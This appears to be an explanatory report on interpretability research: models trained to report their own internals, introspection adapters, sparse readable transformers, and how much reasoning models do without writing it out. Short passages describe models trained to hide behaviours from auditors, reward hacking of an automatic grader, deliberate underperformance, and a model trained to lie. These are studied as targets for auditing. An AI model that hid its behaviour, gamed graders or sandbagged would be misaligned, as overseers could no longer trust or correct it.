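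w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

where a₁ to a₅ are the option's scores for attributes such as ceiling height. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper.

To check the models' reports, Plunkett and colleagues had the models make 5,000 new choices and calculated the weights that best explained them. The reported weights correlated with the calculated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not seen the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result.

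The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. People who report their own weights in similar experiments reach about 0.80 at best.

This training also carried over to 100 new shoppers whose preferences the researchers had not set. The models had to rely on their own idea of, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and the smaller model's from 0.40 to 0.70. Common sense could help here, though, since another model might have similar ideas about Jean Valjean and guess the weights equally well. The new questions were still about weighing attributes, so the experiment doesn't show that the models could describe other kinds of reasoning. Nobody measured whether the training changed the models' general ability.

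### Explaining parts of the network

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went inside the network for their training signal. They used existing interpretability methods to answer three kinds of question about a model:

- What kind of text activates a given feature? If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
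- If activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace some of those from "Paris is the capital of", does the model's answer change, and to what?
- If someone removes the words "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question, does the model's answer change, and to what?

They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to give these answers, leaving the original unchanged, and fine-tuned other models on the same data for comparison. For the second and third questions, the original model was Qwen3-8B, and the scores below count only fully correct answers.

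| Question about Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing activations | 5.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 8.9% | 58.1% | 83.4% |

For the question about features, the original model was Llama 3.1 8B. Its copy scored 76.2 out of 100 on features it had not seen in training, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74.1 for a Llama model almost nine times as large. The copy also learned faster, reaching 71 percent of its final score with 0.8 percent of the training data, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its own, lower final score. The gap was wider for whole activations, which the training had not covered, than for single features.

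Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But two models closely related to the original, Llama 3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77.0 and 77.1 on the same features. A model can therefore explain another model if their activations are similar enough. Song and colleagues had made the same point about models that predict their own behaviour.

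The scores for features also depend on labels that are sometimes wrong. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that scored zero, they attributed about 27 percent of the failures to the trained model and 43.5 percent to poor labels. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". Its official label was about technical terms, but the trained model correctly described it as marking contrasts.

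The main experiments did not test the copy's general ability. Since the original never changed, its owner could keep using it for ordinary work and use the copy only for explanations.

### Adapters for hidden behaviour

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made the explaining part removable. An adapter is a small set of weight changes that an engineer can add to a model and take away again. The researchers began with Llama 3.3 70B and created hundreds of variants, each with a behaviour they had chosen, such as playing down fire risks. They trained a single adapter across these variants so that any variant with the adapter attached would describe its own behaviour. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes a variant's weights as

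θ + τ

where θ is the original model and τ is what fine-tuning changed. The adapter has to put the effect of τ into words, so it isn't trained to explain how the original model reasons.

Shenoy and colleagues could easily check the reports because they knew what they had implanted. They also tried the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to report them. An AI investigator with the adapter included the right behaviour among its ten guesses 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool. In another test, a model had learned 52 ways to exploit the biases of an automatic grader. It reported 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, but never reported their shared aim of getting a high grade.

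*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found a related weakness. A model trained on obvious lies never reported a general habit of giving false information when it had an introspection adapter, but it did in 420 of 500 reports with the paper's own method. A general report, such as "I tend to say things that are not true", predicts far more of the model's behaviour than a report of one lie, such as that the moon is made of cheese.

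The adapter also raises many false alarms. Its reports mentioned deliberate underperformance 33 percent of the time for two models that did this, and 15.8 percent of the time for comparable models that did not. An auditor would have to treat each report as a lead to investigate.

Larger models benefited more from the adapter. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on behaviours absent from the adapter's training data rose from 37.7 percent for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, accuracy stayed below 10 percent at every size. Even a fixed vector added at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports in the 14-billion-weight model, so much of the information must already have been in the model. The main experiments did not test whether a model loses general ability while the adapter is attached, but removing the adapter restores the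 model exactly.

### Reporting on the current forward pass

A model's habits and decision weights persist across many conversations. Two projects in 2026 trained models to report what had just happened inside them.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* used concept injection. In small models, an injection makes "yes" a more likely answer to any question, even whether humans can breathe underwater, so a "yes" doesn't show that the model detected the injection. The researchers instead applied the injection to one of ten sentences and trained the model to say which. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Averaged over many layers and injection strengths, accuracy rose from 9.6 to 60.6 percent in a Llama model with 1 billion weights and from 16.8 to 28.3 percent in one with 8 billion.

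The paper reports that this carried over to a task the models had not trained on, judging which of two injections was stronger. The smallest model's average score rose from 30.2 percent to at most 52.2 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the average only rose from below chance to about chance, although the model was always right at the best setting.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, used no artificial injections. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are. The main example is mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of small networks called experts and a router that selects a few of them for each token. A typical question is which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". The question has one right answer, which nobody can see in the text.

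The training took each correct answer from the same forward pass it was correcting. Training changes the weights, and therefore the router's choices, so an answer recorded earlier might no longer be true. The model could learn to give such an answer only by guessing from the words.

The main test model, LFM2.5, has 32 experts in each of these layers. After training on this question alone, it named the right expert 70.5 percent of the time in free conversation. Picking the most common expert for each word and layer would score 19 percent, and LFM2.5 was right in 62.5 percent of the cases that method got wrong. It could also answer in longer conversations and about words in its own earlier answers about experts.

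LFM2.5 learned almost nothing from training on some of the other questions. It scored 42.1 percent on naming the layer at which its prediction settled, barely above the 40.2 percent that a table of common answers would score. The training also did not produce a general ability to introspect. After learning to report its next-word predictions, the model reported detecting an injected thought in 20.6 percent of trials with an injection and 34.9 percent of trials without one.

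### Changes in general ability

Only the last two of these projects report general ability before and after training. Their main tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Model | What it learned to report | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Which sentence was altered | MMLU | 49.1% | 46.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Which sentence was altered | MMLU | 69.6% | 67.7% |
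| LFM2.5 | Top-ranked expert | MATH-500 | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| LFM2.5 | All 12 kinds of internal state | MATH-500 | 87.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | Four facts about experts | MATH-500 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | Next-word predictions (first training stage only) | MATH-500 | 98.0% | 76.2% |

Both papers conclude that the training preserves general ability, but some of these results don't fully support that. Geiping attributes the large losses to poorly chosen training settings. The Qwen3.6 results partly support this explanation, since the model learned to report on its experts with almost no loss in mathematics, though its instruction-following score fell by 3.1 points.

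The Llama models that learned the most about themselves did not lose the most ability, which is evidence against the idea that self-knowledge itself uses up ability. Training the smallest model with random noise in place of concepts taught it little, bringing it to 14.9 percent on the ten-sentence task, but lowered its MMLU score by 3 points. Training it with concepts brought it to 60.6 percent and lowered its MMLU score by 2.4 points. In the 8-billion-weight model, always injecting at the same layer taught less than varying the layer and lowered the score four times as much. Fine-tuning on any narrow task can damage a model's other skills, and that seems a likelier cause of the losses than self-knowledge.

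The tests are also noisy. The Qwen3.6 model that lost 21.8 points on MATH-500 gained 30 points on a set of competition problems, so the scores may partly reflect changes in how it writes its answers.

### Reading a model from outside

Engineers can avoid any such loss by leaving the model unchanged and training a second one to interpret it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In one demonstration, a model had to lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the goal from that model's activations.

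This makes the first model easier for others to understand but gives it no self-knowledge, because its weights stay the same and it never receives the oracle's answers. Users also have to trust the oracle, which is another opaque network. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Its answers would then show what the first model had read, but not what the model was doing with it.

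Li and colleagues used a method between an oracle and a self-report. For two of their three questions, they fed activations from the original model into a copy of it, as with an oracle, but the copy started out identical to the model it described.

A model that learns to report some of its internal states doesn't necessarily become easier for other systems to read, either. Geiping found that simple classifiers read LFM2.5's internal states about as accurately after it had learned to report some of them as they did before.

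### Live computation or learned fact?

A model's correct report about itself may come from the computation it describes or from a memorised fact. Training on Macbeth's choices could make a model prefer high ceilings when it chooses for him, and separately make it memorise that he likes them. Its report would be true, but would stay the same if someone later altered the part of the network that makes the choices, like the thermostat's display after a technician changes the threshold. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this might explain their results.

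Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, call it causal bypassing when an intervention produces an accurate report without going through the internal state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found something similar in models fine-tuned only on correct reports. These models described a signal well during normal processing, but when the researchers changed the signal directly, the reports mostly did not change to match. Including such changes in training fixed most of the problem without making the normal reports worse.

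Binder and colleagues found some earlier evidence that a model's trained self-reports can track changes in its behaviour. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model got no further training in prediction, but its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent.

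*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) counts a model's report about itself as correct if it agrees with what the model does, regardless of whether the model looked inward or relied on general knowledge about language models. By this standard, reinforcement learning improved three open models overall. But even leading models fail some simple cases. In one, two models said that an edit to the prompt would not change the answer, but the answer changed from 623 to 622.

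*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) distinguishes self-simulation, which reproduces the output of one forward pass, from describing a disposition, such as how often a model agrees with a certain kind of question. Because a disposition is a pattern over many answers, a model may be able to know it only as a learned fact. The paper notes that models agree at similar rates overall, so a model could predict its own rate from knowledge of models in general. The models in the study therefore learn to predict how much more often they endorse a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no", because this difference varies much more between models.

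Questions about experts are a better test of whether a report comes from the live computation. When two experts are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences can change which one the router ranks first even though the text is identical, so the model can identify the winner only from the computation. On these ties, LFM2.5 usually named one of the two candidates but picked the winner no more often than chance. It did somewhat better when Geiping forced the router to make different choices, staying well above chance except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. Later layers receive much of the information that the router used, so the model may be approximately recomputing the router's result instead of reading it.

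## Weight-sparse transformers, built to be readable

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with so few connections that a person can trace some of their behaviour from input to output. This simplifies the computation itself, which training a model to describe itself does not do. The team also measured how well these models predicted text, so their experiments show how much predictive ability is lost when a model is made easier to read.

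### Removing almost all the connections

An ordinary, or dense, transformer has hardly any weights that are exactly zero, so each neuron reads every number in the running list for its token and writes back to all of them. Researchers suspect that this lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons that also serve other concepts, which they call superposition. A neuron with only a few connections is much less able to share concepts in this way.

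Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

To measure legibility, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an automatic search deleted as many parts of the model as it could while the rest still did the task. The search tried to minimise

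task loss + c × number of parts kept

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer, and c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The researchers usually required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent. They froze each deleted part at its average value over ordinary text, so it carried no information about the current input. The remaining parts are the circuit for the task. The researchers count its edges, the nonzero weights connecting its parts, and treat a circuit with fewer edges as more legible.

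### How one model closes a string

Python programmers can put a piece of text in double or single quotation marks, but the opening and closing marks must match. After print("hello, the model should therefore predict a double mark. Its circuit relies on an attention head, which compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token so far. The better they match, the more the head copies of that token's *value*. The circuit works like this:

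1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer produces two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark and so detects that a string has started. The other gives the type, positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key. The query from the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the type as its value and copies it to the last token.
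4. A positive number leads the model to predict a double mark, and a negative number a single one.

The circuit has 12 parts and 9 edges. Its main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so even here most of their connections do something else. Across the tasks, the circuits worked with the rest of the network frozen, and deleting them from an intact model badly damaged its performance.

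This explanation comes from the sparse model's circuit, unlike Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59, which did not match Claude's circuit. But the researchers had to work it out, and the sparse model can't report any of it. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

### A failure the researchers could predict

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It needs two at the end of a list nested inside another list. One number marks every opening bracket, an attention head averages this number over all the tokens so far, and a second head triggers two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

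An average is an unreliable way to count. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to leave out a bracket at the end of a long nested list, and it did. They also got it to add an extra bracket to a simple list by putting an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier code comment.

The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability, so being readable did not make the sparse model more brittle. Reading it exposed a weakness that it shared with the unreadable dense models. By contrast, nobody found KataGo's weakness against rings by reading its network.

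### What legibility costs

When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

At a fixed model size, making a model more legible makes it less capable. Removing more weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. The best available combinations of capability and interpretability form a curve, called the capability-interpretability frontier, along which improving one reduces the other.

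When the researchers enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. A larger network has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

Much of the extra compute is due to hardware. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on the circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. Scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the faster circuits. Better methods could narrow the gap, but the researchers argue that this kind of sparse model can never use hardware as efficiently as a dense one.

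Gao and colleagues also could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao's team hopes to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but does not expect to train leading models this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers says that having to train a special model is a downside, which the team accepts in return for very clean circuits.

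### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried this with bridges, which translate one model's activations into the other's and back. They placed a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the dense model's usual output.

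The bridges translate a change to one readable number in the sparse model into a change to many activations in the dense one. The researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then set the sparse model's type number to its value for a single mark. When they applied the translated change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

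### Do the circuits show what the model does?

A small circuit is helpful only if the full model works that way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model on two of three tasks. The result on the third was less consistent. But the same search also found circuits for nonsensical behaviour. A circuit that continued a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's needed only about 30 parts to exceed 95 percent accuracy. A circuit for choosing the correct pronoun, which is useful for predicting the stories, needed about 10.

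Some circuits also generalised differently from the model they came from. After "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", for example, the next word should be "him". Drori's largest model predicted the correct pronoun 81 percent of the time even when both names had the same gender. The search for circuits used only examples with one man and one woman, and many of the circuits it found failed almost completely when the genders matched, apparently because they predicted whichever pronoun did not fit the second name.

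Drori set deleted parts to zero instead of their average values because this gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks using averages might have been more faithful, but the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 parts. This is a criticism of the search for circuits, not of sparse training, but it leaves open whether sparse models would have much smaller circuits than dense models under a stricter test.

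Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and record where in ordinary text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the word is *import* or *from*". The rule passes only if restoring the weight just where the rule applies undoes at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25 percent. The rule must also hold reliably on new text.

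By this standard, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model had a reliable rule. Only 1.5 percent did in Drori's dense model, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, another small dense model. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to interpret, even without a search for circuits. Still, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule, partly because the rules could describe little beyond a few neighbouring tokens. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

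### Limiting active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept all the weights and limited how many neurons could be active. They trained their main model, which has five layers, on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active for each token, so each neuron has to specialise.

To test this, a language model described a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to judge which new passages would activate it. It was right 86.6 percent of the time for neurons in the sparse model and 60.5 percent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to reach that loss.

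Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and found that the loss approximately followed

loss = 1.70 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the width of the MLP layers relative to the rest of the model and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide compensates for this. That is a much lower price than Gao and colleagues', but it buys less, because the remaining neurons can still have dense connections. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for models that have to learn more than simple stories.

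Barez and colleagues describe an earlier attempt that shows how such a constraint can mislead. It made strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones, and more neurons came to represent a single concept each. But the network still encoded many concepts in the weak signals, which a later rescaling step amplified again.

### A language model with named concepts

The largest model in this group is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, with 8 billion weights. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain, it has an extra module just before the output, where a possible next token's score is a sum:

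score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The company's software labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to predict these labels. The model also learned concepts that nobody had named. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each score, so a user can look up how much each one contributed and increase or decrease that amount.

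Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without this module, using amounts of compute that varied about a thousandfold. They conclude that the module adds a small overhead that stays constant as scale increases, and that their measures of legibility improve. One reason the overhead is small is that the module hardly grows with the model, making up 89 percent of a model with 10 million weights but only 4 percent of Steerling-8B. The small models also leave much uncertain. For the version with concepts, estimates of the lowest loss that unlimited training could reach ranged from 0.14 to 2.47.

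Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. A model with such a module can therefore be useful. We can't tell from these scores how much the module reduces performance, if at all, because the models also differ in their training data.

Steerling-8B is also only partly readable. About 88 percent of the score passes through the module, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. The team kept the remainder because removing it in a smaller trial reduced the model's ability too much. The layers that determine which concepts are active are an ordinary, opaque network. Like AlphaGo's search tree, the module shows how judgements combine but not where they come from. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

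### Rudin's case for readable models

All these projects are based on the assumption that making a model legible reduces its performance, and they aim to limit that loss. Rudin argues that for many practical problems there is no loss. She criticises a well-known chart of the supposed trade-off, from the US defence research agency DARPA, because it isn't based on data and its axes have no units.

In a passage quoted in TechTalks' *The dangers of trusting black-box machine learning* (2020), she limits her claim to "structured data with meaningful features", such as a table with columns for age and income. She finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. Legibility can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find and correct its mistakes.

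One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. She compares it with a short list of rules that a computer learned from data on defendants in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
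- anyone with more than three previous offences.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made a similar comparison in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), using records of about 7,000 defendants from the same county:

| Model | Information about the defendant | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Secret formula, based on a long questionnaire | 65.4% |
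| Complex statistical model | Seven facts | 65.2% |
| Simple weighted sum | Seven facts | 66.6% |
| Simple weighted sum | Age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. A data set usually allows many models that are almost equally accurate. If this group is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read, though finding it may take a lot of computation. So a good opaque model is not evidence that a good readable one is impossible, although some problems may still have no readable solution.

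### Why language may be different

A person can understand a column headed "previous convictions", but a language model starts with tokens, and most of its work is turning them into useful features. A short rule over those features could be readable even if the process that produced them was not, as with the concepts in Steerling-8B.

Accuracy on the court data is also limited, because rearrest depends on many things that no record contains. Every model in the table levels off at around two-thirds correct, so a simple one can easily tie. A language model keeps improving as it learns more facts and patterns, and a list of three rules would do far worse. A readable language model therefore can't be small, and at best people could read any part they chose, but not all of it at once.

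A weaker form of Rudin's argument does apply to language models. Models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. Gao and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both found such pairs, but the readable models have so far been larger or needed more compute to train.

### If the price falls with scale

If the frontier keeps improving as models grow, we can infer little from the weakness of today's readable models about how powerful a readable model could be. Even if readable models always needed a fixed multiple of the compute, they could still reach the same abilities later. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability fell tenfold each year. A readable model that needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as its opaque rival would then arrive two or three years later. A company might not accept that delay, but it would not be evidence that readable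 systems must reason worse.

Gao and colleagues have shown this improvement only on simple tasks so far. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if their method scales well, so people would need other programs to help read them. They also accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

The value of a readable design also depends on how unreadable ordinary models are. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense model's computation can be described about as sparsely with its own MLP neurons as with features extracted by a separately trained network. If so, ordinary models may already have some of the readability that sparse training provides.

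Gao and colleagues also suggest that developers could train a bridged sparse model on only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception, and leave the rest of the dense model unexplained. Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't require training a sparse model, though it has a drawback of its own.

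## How much reasoning a language model can do without writing it down

A chain of thought shows only the reasoning that a model writes down, but a model can also reason inside its forward passes. A standard transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning this way, because long step-by-step work has to pass through the text. Written reasoning is therefore both the part of a language model that people can read most easily and the source of much of its power. Models can still do a lot without it, and in 2026 one model began to solve, without writing out its reasoning, problems that earlier models could solve only by writing theirs out.

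### Why long reasoning has to go through the text

During a forward pass, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a late layer back to an early one. If a model finishes one step of a calculation in its last layer, it has no layers left for the second step. It can continue only by writing a token, which enters the next forward pass at the first layer.

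This restricts sequential work but hardly restricts the total amount. A machine that can add many pairs at once needs only 20 rounds to add a million numbers, since each round halves the count. Scrambling a number a million times by some fixed rule seems to need a million rounds, because each scramble starts from the previous result. A transformer is much better suited to the first kind of task than the second, unless it can write down intermediate results.

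Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this idea into a number. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the network f is then

Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all allowed circuits that compute f, of the circuit's longest path from input to output

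A circuit is allowed if its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights. This excludes a table with the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but impossibly large. The *opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between points that a person can read, such as the tokens.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

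- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps: one multiplication and one check for a negative value.
- The second takes 4: one multiplication, two rounds to add four numbers, and one check.
- The output takes 3: one multiplication and two rounds of adding.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would add only two steps, one for each longer sum.

For Gemma 3 27B, the same method gives a bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. For the longest text the model accepts, the bound is 11,662, and only 340 of that comes from the text's length. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the possible depth of the whole computation rises to more than 11 million.

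Each of these 11,662 steps is much smaller than a thought. Adding up 5,000 products takes 13 of them, and the model may not use most of the depth for any one line of reasoning. The figure is also an upper bound, since nobody knows the shallowest circuit that would do the same job.

### Designs that remove the limit

Let L be the number of layers, D the length of the list of numbers for each token, T the number of tokens, and C the number of reasoning steps that a model takes without writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how the bound grows in three designs:

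| Design | The bound grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Model that reasons in hidden vectors | L × C × (log T + log D) |

A transformer gains little depth from a longer text because its bound rises with log T, where T is the number of tokens. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million only doubles log T. A recurrent network's bound rises with T, which becomes a thousand times larger. A third design feeds the network's final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word, so each step adds the depth of a full forward pass. A model that stored activations in a lasting memory and kept reworking them would have no bound in these terms.

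The result for hidden vectors assumes that people can't read them, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find a way to. They have no exact test of what counts as readable. They argue that people can read tokens because models learn to produce them by imitating human writing, but that way of training could change.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a more precise but fairly permissive definition of the readable points and a slightly different way of counting steps. Broadly, a model's text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-made material, even if later training has made it hard to follow. A standard transformer's depth is then roughly

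layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. No open-source model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and the figure has hardly grown in recent years.

Models can gain ability without gaining depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion weights, about 11 billion of them active for each token. Their bound for Gemma 3 12B, which is much smaller overall, is 8,754. Developers have also let models write for longer, which adds depth through steps that people can read.

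### Three minutes of unwritten work

A depth bound does not show how much a model can do in one pass. *Think Fast* (June 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects, without letting them write any reasoning before answering. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues summarise the work in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

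They rated each question by how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times from examples. They then fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a log t + b))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are fitted to the results. The *no-CoT time horizon* is the t at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The model may answer almost at once, so the horizon measures how hard the questions are.

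GPT-5.5's time horizon for reasoning without writing it down was about 3 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though the doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

As a check on the human times, Ward and colleagues also rated each question by the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight. On this scale, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out any reasoning, and the doubling time was 437 days.

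Kwa and colleagues had earlier measured a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could write as much as they liked. Unwritten reasoning took 246 days to double even in the subject where it improved fastest, though the tasks differ. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later gains, up to GPT-5.5, came from reasoning that the models wrote out in plain text.

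The 3-minute figure is rough. Its 95 percent interval runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, and some questions test memory more than reasoning. The figure may also be too low, because reasoning models rarely have to answer without writing out their reasoning, and a better prompt might improve their results.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, three months after *Think Fast*. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) uses 37 of the same benchmarks and puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even 15 minutes is twice what the trend predicted for 2028.

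Astra's horizon, the problem length at which its success rate would fall to half, was hard to measure because it got at least 98 percent of the answers right on ten benchmarks and the set had too few long problems. A curve fitted to the short-answer results alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this implausible, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was 43 minutes and the interval extended to 5 hours.

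A commenter asked what evidence supported the imaginary failures. One of the researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some puzzles that take people minutes, so it would presumably fail much longer ones. That seems right, but it doesn't determine how many benchmarks of longer puzzles to add. The estimate depends heavily on that number, so the range of 15 to 40 minutes is partly a judgement.

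The scores themselves are firmer evidence that something changed:

| Task, answered with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, abstract pattern puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
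| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, but its progress was very uneven. Its horizon was 15 seconds for KenKen and 24 minutes for competition mathematics. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 lowers the overall horizon to between 60 and 90 seconds, with or without the imaginary benchmarks.

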